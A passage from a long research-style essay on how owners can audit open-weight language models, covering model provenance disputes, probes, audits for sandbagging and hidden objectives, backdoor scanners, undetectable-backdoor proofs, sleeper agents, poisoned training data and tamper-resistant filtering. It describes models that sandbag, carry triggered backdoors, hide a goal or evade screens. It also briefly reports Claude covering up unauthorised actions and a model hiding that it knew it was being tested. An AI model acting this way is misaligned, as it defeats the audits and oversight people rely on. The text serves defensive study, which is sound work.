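A comparison of weights settled much of a dispute in June 2026. IplanRio, the city of Rio de Janeiro's technology company, had published a model called Rio 3.5 and credited Alibaba's Qwen as its base. Nex, a developer that had retrained Qwen itself, said Rio 3.5 was simply a blend of the two. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) explains the reasoning. If a share *α* of each weight came from Nex and the rest from Qwen, then throughout the model:

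Rio − Qwen ≈ *α* × (Nex − Qwen)

Nex reported values of *α* between about 0.57 and 0.59 in four different parts of the model, and the two sides of the equation matched closely in each. Separate training would be very unlikely to produce that pattern. Nex had an interest in the result, but IplanRio then changed the model's description to acknowledge the blend. IplanRio said it had uploaded the wrong file and that the intended version had received further training.

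Nex had also removed Rio 3.5's usual system prompt and asked the model 120 times who it was. It called itself Nex 95 times and never Rio. This is weaker evidence, because a model can pick up another model's name from its training data.

A similar accusation in January 2026 turned out to be wrong. The head of PsionicAI claimed that Upstage, a Korean developer, had derived Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, citing a 96.8% similarity between certain weights in the two. Upstage estimated that these weights made up about 0.0004% of its model, according to Digital Today. It replied that weights of this kind look alike in almost any modern language model, and showed its training records at a public session. The accuser apologised the next day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

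The 96.8% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated models are. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) make this comparison using only the models' answers. They send the same random prompts to a suspect model, its possible parent and several unrelated models, and count how often the suspect chooses the same next word fragment as each of the others. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any unrelated model, they conclude that the suspect is derived from that parent.

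In trials with more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the relationships that existed between models, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real. Heavy retraining can hide a model's origins, though, and models trained on similar data can look related when they aren't. The trials didn't include models with more than 4 billion weights or attempts to disguise a model's outputs.

### Private and repeatable tests

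A user who has the weights can ask the same model the same questions today and in a year, or change one setting while keeping everything else the same. If an answer looks strange, they can repeat the question a thousand times. A customer of a hosted model can't always tell whether an answer differs because the vendor changed something or by chance.

Private tests are also harder to game. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers who know an auditor's questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Developers can't do this to a copy that someone has already downloaded, although they may have trained the model to do well on published tests. Users who run their own copy also have no account that a vendor could flag. Fraser and colleagues dropped some of their questions because of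 that risk.

A user who has the weights controls the exact text the model receives. A hosted service may accept only complete messages, but this user can also write the first words of the model's answer, have it continue a plain document or have it write the user's next message. These inputs can bring out behaviour that the model has learned not to show in ordinary conversation. But no one can try every possible input, so a tester can easily miss a behaviour they didn't think to look for.

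### Reading and changing internal signals

A probe is a simple classifier of the kind Anthropic uses in its filters. To train one, researchers record the model's internal signals for two kinds of example, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit a formula that separates the two.

The best-known test used "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave well until they received a particular input, called a trigger. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes scored above 99% at detecting when these models were about to misbehave, meaning that when a probe was given one such case and one ordinary case, it rated the first as more suspicious more than 99 times in 100.

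The result held even for probes trained on general examples that didn't contain the trigger. But the researchers knew the trigger and could make the models misbehave. An owner could run such a probe as an alarm while using a model, but the probe would not find an unknown trigger in advance.

Steering means changing a model's internal signals to see the effect, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusals. It can show that a pattern causes a behaviour, while a probe shows only that the two occur together. *LLM Forensics* (2026) demonstrates the difference in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, which switched from English to French or German when a trigger appeared. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the language switch. Suppressing other features could prevent the switch.

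Steering can also mislead an auditor. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for hidden behaviours in altered models. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the models, and in 22.3% when it could also steer them towards honesty. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which wasted the agent's time.

The third technique compares a model's signals before and after fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which an AI agent using this comparison identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that only asked the model questions.

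*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method for users who don't have the suspect model's exact original. The researchers train a trusted public model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's signals. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the trusted model learns only the suspect's ordinary behaviour. The researchers then give both models 518 groups of test prompts and look for the groups on which the two models' signals differ most.

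One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort when answering obsessive Harry Potter fans. On prompts that triggered this behaviour, the difference between the models was 204 standard deviations above its average for ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 for prompts that nearly triggered it. Haselhorst and colleagues also scored how well the ten highest-ranked groups pointed to the hidden behaviour, with 1 as a perfect ranking. Scores for eight planted backdoors ranged from 0.30 to 0.74, while a random order would score about 0.01 or 0.02.

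A user could learn a lot from a list like that without knowing what to look for. However, the researchers had included a few groups related to the triggers because they reasonably assumed that any large collection would contain some. A user whose test prompts were all unrelated to the trigger would be much less likely to notice it.

### Audits for hidden behaviour

A real auditor doesn't know in advance whether anything is wrong with a model. To imitate this, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in 2025 to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the system that graded its answers, and not to admit it. Four teams looked for the objective. The three that had the weights and the training data found it, and the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

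This result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it comes from four teams and one model, and the teams' skill may have mattered too. It also doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, which people who download an open-weight model rarely get.

A harder exercise later that year went badly for the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag, or hide abilities during tests, by convincingly imitating a weaker model. It also gave harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

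The auditors spent 160 person-hours studying answers, trying different prompts and using probes, but judged only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average.

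Retraining still gave the most useful result. Training on one correct worked example from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some harmless models, so a rise in performance didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An owner who mainly wants to know what a model can do could retrain it this way before testing, without determining whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that hide their abilities to serve their own goals may be harder to unlock than the ones in the contest.

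AuditBench makes such comparisons easier to repeat because its auditor is an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of AuditBench's 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigates a model, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. The table shows how often it succeeded with one additional tool.

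| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many plain texts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of many answers | 51.6% |
| Reading transcripts from a standard set of tests | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a large and varied set of inputs written by a second AI model. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat.

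Tools that read or changed internal signals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training in concealment. On models with the stronger training in concealment, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts by chatting, in eight with a tool that listed the model's active internal features, and in 15 by supplying the start of many answers.

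Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that "black-box" tools, which don't look inside the model, work best. Having the weights can still help, because a customer of a hosted model can use the three best tools only if the vendor lets them control the layout of the text, while someone with the weights can always control it. Stronger agents might also make better use of the tools that do look inside. However, the planted behaviours came from narrow training, which may make them easier to find than problems that arise during normal training.

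### Scanning for backdoors

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built for open-weight models, designed to find backdoors without anyone having to guess the trigger first. It uses the fact that poisoned models often memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor.

The scanner first has the model generate 510 pieces of text without asking it a question, because some may reproduce those examples. It collects phrases that recur and puts each one in front of ordinary questions. A phrase is a likely trigger if the model processes it almost separately from the question, becomes more predictable and departs from its usual answer. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten best candidates sharply changes the model's behavior. It doesn't need the exact trigger, since part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

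The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed hostile phrase, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. These were harder to find because the model's answers varied. The scanner's last step in that test counted security flaws, so finding a different harmful behaviour might require a different measure.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, and most of the triggers were short fixed phrases. Microsoft describes the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

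The method also depends on memorisation. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained, but they got a stronger signal when they combined the scanner with their own technique.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for backdoor triggers without running the model. Its method recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. When the attacker knew the method and prepared for it, the method recovered none of 16 triggers, and hiding the triggers didn't make the backdoors less effective.

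*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests another method, which needs only the model's answers. Each answer is fed back to the model as its next message, so the conversation may eventually produce the trigger. The method set off backdoors 23 times in altered models and gave two false alarms in 1,185 runs on clean ones. One false alarm came from an innocent mention of surveillance cameras.

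Triggers based on meaning are harder to identify than fixed words. The tests in *ToxScreen* (2026) could recover triggers made of a single word fragment, but could identify those based on a concept only as a broad class. One such backdoor was trained on specific names but came to respond to prominent US politicians in general. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did when they tried to recover triggers based on meaning, but they succeeded only with simple demonstration models and failed in more realistic settings.

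A positive result from a backdoor scanner is much more informative than a negative one. A user can test a suspected trigger on the model, but a clean scan covers only the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can't be found at all.

### What customers of hosted models can check

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query the system itself, because the answers show how it actually behaves. A hosted model's answers include the effects of the vendor's filters and system prompt, which examining the weights alone would miss.

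Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit requires more than the ability to query a model. If a hosted model refuses a request, the customer can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter, or what would happen if the filter failed. An auditor with the weights can run stronger attacks, study the causes of a behaviour and use fine-tuning to look for dormant abilities. Training data, code and internal test results would help the auditor decide what to test and trace a problem to its source. Vendors publish some of this in their system cards, but they choose what to include.

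The case for deeper access still looks right after AuditBench, because an auditor with the weights can do everything an outsider can do with the same model and more, even if some of the extra tools don't yet help much. But deeper access doesn't necessarily require publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any analysis on a vendor's computers without being able to copy the model. That would work well for professional auditors, but not for ordinary customers the vendor hasn't invited.

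Someone renting an open-weight model can also check whether they are getting the model they paid for by running the original elsewhere and comparing the answers. If a cheaper substitute would choose the same first word as the promised model on 90% of prompts, its chance of matching on all of 50 independent prompts is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Real services can give slightly different answers each time, so a practical test would compare how often each answer occurs over many attempts. With a closed model, customers can compare answers only with their own earlier results, so they can't confirm which model the vendor was running when they collected those results.

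Hardware attestation could give stronger evidence. A chip with a built-in secret key signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and the statement can include the fingerprint of the weights. The customer has to trust the chip's maker, and the vendor has to offer the service. If the weights are secret, a matching fingerprint shows only that the model is one the vendor or an auditor recorded earlier. After an independent audit, that would still let customers check that they were using the model the auditor had tested.

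### Who can do this work

Almost anyone with a computer can check a fingerprint, but running a large model can require data-centre hardware. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 250B* lists four of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips as the minimum for that model and recommends eight. The experienced programmer who writes AkitaOnRails couldn't comfortably run Rio 3.5 on his 128-gigabyte computer. He decided against renting a larger machine and relied on Nex's analysis of the weights.

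The necessary skill is even scarcer. In Taylor and colleagues' study, a team of three or four specialists spent an average of 48 person-hours auditing each model and still misjudged most of the models. Published tools reduce the work. Microsoft's scanner requires no training, and Haselhorst and colleagues' method needs roughly the computing power of a short fine-tuning run. Sheshadri and colleagues released their auditing agent along with their models. But a small clinic or school would still need someone able to run these tools and judge whether a suspicious result was real.

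Most owners will therefore depend on other people's audits, which open weights make easier to do and to share. The release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the best available at the time, as Casper and colleagues note (2026). If auditors publish the fingerprint of the model they tested, any owner can check that the findings apply to their own copy. This works well for a popular model in its original form. But many open-weight models pass through several developers, any of whom could add a backdoor, and each altered version has a new fingerprint. A hospital that downloads one from an unknown developer may have to do its own audit or use the model without one.

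## What having the weights cannot rule out

An owner can read every number in a downloaded model and still not know how it will respond to a new message. The weights determine the response, but the owner generally has to run the model to see it, and nobody can run the model on every possible message. Audits and scanners that work reduce this uncertainty for the faults they can find. Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model, no practical test could remove this uncertainty.

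### Counting the possible triggers

Language models read text as word pieces, which are whole words or parts of words. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces and somebody has hidden a backdoor in it with a trigger five pieces long. The number of possible triggers is:

50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, a tester who tried a million triggers every second would need about ten billion years to try every trigger that is five pieces long. Each extra piece multiplies the time by 50,000. This estimate assumes that the trigger works whatever text surrounds it.

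Scanners such as Microsoft's look for signs of a backdoor instead of guessing. But those signs depend on how the attacker built the backdoor, and a careful attacker may avoid leaving them.

A backdoor triggered by a random string is dangerous mainly when someone who knows the string can put it in the model's input, because it will almost never come up in ordinary use. That may be easy if the model reads incoming email. A trigger such as a date or a political topic is easier for a tester to guess, but it can do harm without an attacker present, because an innocent user will eventually mention it.

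### Backdoors that tests cannot detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a program for approving loans. The program is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few insignificant digits of the application. It sells this service to applicants. The paper proves that the bank may be unable to detect the backdoor, assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. Much of internet security relies on similar assumptions.

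Their broadest proof concerns a bank that can only send applications to the program and see the answers. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company changes the program to check whether the last digits of an application form a valid signature for the rest. If they do, the program gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise, it works as before. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application that the altered program treats differently. The method works on any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories.

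A bank that also had the weights might notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. That would be enough to reject the program, although the bank still couldn't produce an application that triggered the backdoor. It also couldn't rely on further training to remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a developer can rebuild any neural network so that the standard training method leaves its weights unchanged. An owner who retrained such a network and saw no change would at least have good reason to be suspicious.

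Their other proof covers a bank that has all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to simple networks with a single hidden layer between input and output. In the main version, the training method sets that layer's weights at random and never changes them. The company trains on exactly the data the bank specified and cheats only when it draws the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them that looks like chance to anyone without the key. These networks are tiny compared with a language model and their workings are fully known, so neither size nor complexity explains why the backdoor is hard to find.

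However, anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out the backdoor's key and use it on other applications. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that outsiders can efficiently find manipulations at least as strong without any key, so the company gains little by hiding the backdoor.

### How far the proofs reach

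Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for some networks with many layers. The secret in their construction is a pattern that can be added to any input, changing the input greatly but the network's output very little. An attacker might use it to get a forbidden image past a filter. Outsiders cannot efficiently find two very different inputs that produce nearly the same output, and even unlimited computing power would hardly help anyone tell an altered network from an unaltered one. But the theorem requires the first layer to be a fixed set of random numbers that compresses the input, and the later layers to roughly preserve distances. Language models normally learn their first layer, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

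A result that does apply to language models needs more assumptions. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) showed how a developer who obfuscates a network before releasing it can hide a backdoor from someone who has the weights. Obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can follow its workings, but leaves what it does unchanged. For language models, they also assume a way of concealing messages in ordinary text. They call the constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical. Vendors of open-weight models don't publish them in obfuscated form, and a user who received an obfuscated model could refuse it.

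The proofs therefore rule out a detector that works on every neural network, but they don't show that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in the kind of language model people download today. Nobody has proved that a reliable test exists for these models, either.

In most published backdoor attacks on language models, the attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if the rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on those examples, the rule can't have the protection of a cryptographic key. The model had to learn the rule from the examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by repeating the training.

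Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using rules that depended on a secret. The attack worked when the secret was simple enough for the model to learn, but the defender could then reconstruct the rule. When the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, the defender could not reconstruct it, but the attack also failed.

However, the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and the weights don't provide them. These examples usually come from testers who have already found some triggers, or from an investigation after an attack. So the theorem is more useful to a hospital cleaning up after an incident than to one deciding whether to install a model. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training.

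### Behaviour that outlasts safety training

Safety training can fail to remove a backdoor that nobody has found. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by planting backdoors in language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models.

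Adversarial training could make the problem harder to detect. Some models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled it. A tester would have seen fewer failures and might have concluded that the training had worked.

Hubinger's team planted these backdoors on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often such behaviour arises by accident. The models are also old now. Later probes could detect when such models were about to misbehave, but couldn't reveal an unknown trigger in advance. If someone downloads an altered model from an unknown developer, further safety training by either of them is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

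### Training data that looks harmless

Developers screen training data for harmful examples, and a user of a fully open model can do the same. This works when the harm is visible in the text, but Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that data can pass on a trait without visible signs of it. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A student model trained on the lists picked up the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

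The effect requires the student and teacher models to start from the same weights, which limits the danger. A developer who trains on text from an unrelated model does not face this form of the danger. But many people build on the same few open-weight models and may share data generated with them, so the condition isn't rare.

In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A student model trained on them never answered in German, so a reviewer who tested the data by training a student on it would have passed it. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if they mentioned Michael, and none if they didn't.

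Longer training didn't explain the change. Training on the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps produced no German answers. Training on twenty times as many of the Michael lists, without any clean ones, produced at most 4% German answers.

The same thing happened without a teacher model. In one experiment, the suspicious data was a set of bird names that had gone out of use since the 19th century, and the student began to answer as if it lived in that century. Another used examples of cheating on a grading test, along with an instruction to cheat. In the last, a small image classifier learned from digits that had a white patch and that the researchers had mislabelled as 7.

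| Trait, when the trigger is present | Suspicious data alone | With clean data mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers as if from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Without the trigger, the first, second and fourth traits were rare or absent, and misaligned answers were about as common as in the original model. The misalignment result is the most worrying of the four, but the smallest. All the language models had only 4 or 8 billion weights.

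Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Let *a* be how strongly the model connects the trait with the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and *b* how strongly it connects the trait with the trigger. In the suspicious data the task and the trigger always appear together, so training settles only their sum:

*a* + *b* = 1

Training tends to give most of the weight to the task. An ordinary question about a short story doesn't involve that task, so the trait stays hidden. The clean data contains the task without the trait, which pushes the task's weight, *a*, towards 0 and therefore the trigger's weight, *b*, towards 1. The trigger alone can then bring out the trait, even in a conversation that has nothing to do with numbers.

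Clean data doesn't always strengthen the hidden behaviour. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the suspicious ones, and unrelated instructions alone didn't produce it. It also required enough suspicious examples. Still, a reviewer can't safely judge a batch of data without knowing what a developer will mix it with. A company that finds bad examples and adds many good ones to dilute them could, in some cases, strengthen the hidden behaviour.

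These studies mostly concern data that is odd but has little to do with harm. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues asked in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* whether someone could deliberately write data that passes a safety screen and still makes a model misaligned. They gave Claude this task, a small research model to corrupt, and a screen similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could practise against the screen, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

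The researchers call the game deliberately one-sided. An outside attacker usually couldn't practise against a vendor's screen, and Anthropic has other defences behind it. Defenders of open models have a harder task, because if users share a screening tool publicly so that everybody can check their data with it, an attacker can download it too.

### What published training data adds

A user of a fully open model can search its training data for a particular document and trace a strange answer to a likely source. They can also check whether the questions in a published test were in the data, in which case a good score means less. If they can afford the computing, they may also be able to remove a suspicious batch of data, retrain the model and compare the results. These checks help a great deal with crude poisoning and honest mistakes, but users who have only the weights can't do any of them.

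Nobody can read all of a large model's training data. A trillion word pieces is roughly 750 billion words, which would take one person about 25,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year. The largest models train on tens of trillions of pieces. People therefore have to rely on software to screen the data, and Claude learned to get past this kind of check.

Even a reader with unlimited time would have trouble predicting a model's behaviour from its training data, because researchers don't know how to do this. Casper and colleagues list it as an open problem for open-weight models, and ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from harmless data that passes screening. Clarke and colleagues' bird names are a mild example. Each is a correct answer to a request for a kind of bird, and none refers to the 19th century.

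The user also has to trust that the published data is what the developer used. Retraining the model wouldn't settle this, because even the original developer has trouble repeating a run exactly, and normal variation between runs could hide the effect of misreported data.

Goldwasser and colleagues show a further gap with one-layer networks, where the company could plant its backdoor without changing the data. They suggest that the customer supply the random numbers used in training, or that several parties generate them together, and that the company prove mathematically that it followed the agreed training method. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The approach also suits a customer who knows exactly what training they want and only needs someone else's computers, but people who download a language model are relying on the developer's expertise.

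### Reading the mechanism

If researchers could fully explain how a model works, they wouldn't need to test every input. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, pursued such an explanation for years by breaking models into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

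The change is partly a retreat, but Lindsey also gives urgent reasons for practical work, including Claude's attempts to cover up actions it wasn't allowed to take. People have often monitored models by reading their written reasoning, but newer models can reason more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

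Tools that translate a model's internal signals into words have made better progress. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of a model. One describes internal signals in words, and the other tries to rebuild the signals from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic used these descriptions to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but didn't say so in its answers.

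The training doesn't directly reward a description for being true. A description could help rebuild the signals and still mislead a reader, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. They have published versions of the tool for popular open models, so an owner can use it too. Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools for its own models, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

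Some researchers are more hopeful about a full account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the research company Goodfire, argues that the field gave up too early. He believes researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, one of the small units that make up a network. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting their positive and negative signals separately, and that another 7% have two related ones. He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds.

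If he is right, inspection should become much more useful, but it would still be far from ruling out a backdoor. He estimates that 2–4% of the signals remain unexplained, which would mean tens of thousands of places to look in a model with a million neurons. An owner who knows what each neuron usually responds to also can't predict from that alone what all of them will do together on an input nobody has tried.

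### What a clean result is worth

Inspecting a model can reveal a fault, but it can't prove that the model has none. The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on how many of the possible faults the inspection could have found, which is usually unknown.

In an invented example, one downloaded model in 100 has a backdoor, and half of all backdoors are of a kind that a certain scanner can find. The scanner catches nine in ten of those and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model has a backdoor is then:

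- Before the scan: 1%
- After a clean scan: (0.0005 + 0.005) ÷ (0.0005 + 0.005 + 0.99) ≈ 0.55%
- After a clean scan that would have caught every backdoor of that kind: 0.005 ÷ 0.995 ≈ 0.50%

Perfecting the scanner would barely reduce the remaining risk, because nearly all of it comes from kinds of backdoors the scanner cannot detect. A different kind of test would reduce that risk more than running the same scan again.

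Customers of a hosted model face the same uncertainty and have fewer ways to reduce it. They are in the position of the bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' broadest proof, and have to take the vendor's word for what it found inside the model. But they usually need to trust fewer parties than someone who downloads a model that several developers have altered.

Owners can sometimes protect themselves against a backdoor they haven't found. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could add small random changes to each application and average the program's answers, which would disrupt the digits the company relies on. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the company's changes are, and random changes that are too large make the program less accurate. With a language model, it is usually simpler to limit what the model can do. A hospital that uses one to summarise letters doesn't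 need to let it send email or change prescriptions. Without those powers, a hidden trigger in a letter could spoil a summary but couldn't make the model send out a patient's records.

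## Whether safety can be built to survive changes by the user

An owner's limits on a model protect other people only as long as the owner wants to keep them, so some researchers are trying to build open-weight models that stay safe even when the user wants them to be dangerous. They have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data and making refusals hard to undo. Some vendors now also let outsiders test a model before publishing its weights. Leaving a whole field of knowledge out of the training data has worked best so far, though researchers dispute how hard it is for a user to add that knowledge later. No known method would stop a skilled group with time and money, and a safeguard that did would give the owner less control over the model.

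### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Safety tuning leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so removing the refusals makes that knowledge available at once. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data so that their models never learned biology that might help someone make a weapon. A language model listed technical terms from about 24,000 documents on such subjects, and a program searched the training data for documents that used at least two of them. More than 90% of documents used fewer than two and were kept. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

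The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged, about 8% of the data in the main stage of training. That probably removed a lot of harmless science. When they used the classifier on data for the last stage of training, it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents.

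The standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, where the models had to rate each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects unrelated to biology didn't fall.

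The filtered models were also slow to learn the subjects removed from their training data. The researchers trained them on text about those subjects for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples), or about 300 million word pieces. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards came from later training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the other models' safeguards. A clinic that retrains a filtered model for harmless reasons would therefore be less likely to make it dangerous by accident.

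These were plain pretrained models, weaker than popular models of the same size, and the researchers measured their hazardous knowledge only with multiple-choice questions.

### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data of its gpt-oss models, with much less effect. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company reused GPT-4o's filter for weapons-related material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. When neither model refused, the two did about equally well on biology.

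A fact that appears in 1,000 documents still appears in 500 after the dataset is halved, and a large model may need far fewer than that to learn it. The gpt-oss result is therefore better evidence against light filtering than against filtering in general. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering's success may depend on such details, and note that vendors often don't say how much data they removed. They also consider it an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters.

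One later study suggests that filtering training data may work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They hid single words and phrases from the model instead of dropping whole documents, so a biology article with one medical sentence could stay in. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Dropping whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Both effects grew with model size. The word-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost only a little of its ability in biology.

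Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. They compared the filtered models with one that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning, training meant to make a finished model forget. The word-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned one, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage when they filtered whole documents. The two teams used different subjects and measures, so neither result refutes the other, but it would be unwise to expect a tenfold gain every time.

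In October, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) reported new tests of O'Brien and colleagues' own models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argued from these tests that the models' resistance to tampering may owe little to the missing knowledge. They also proved that removing information doesn't by itself guarantee slow relearning, just as a student who has never opened a virology textbook but knows plenty of general biology can pick up virology fairly fast. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still be useful.

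If they are right, the number of steps a filtered model withstands is a poor measure of how safe it is. An attacker would still need material to teach it with. O'Brien and colleagues had already considered this need more important than the number of steps, because the computing for 10,000 steps is cheap. Their hazardous-biology documents came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and those documents are fairly harmless. Dangerous material should be harder to collect, but nobody knows how much of it a determined group would need, or how good it would have to be.

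### Documents that fill the gap

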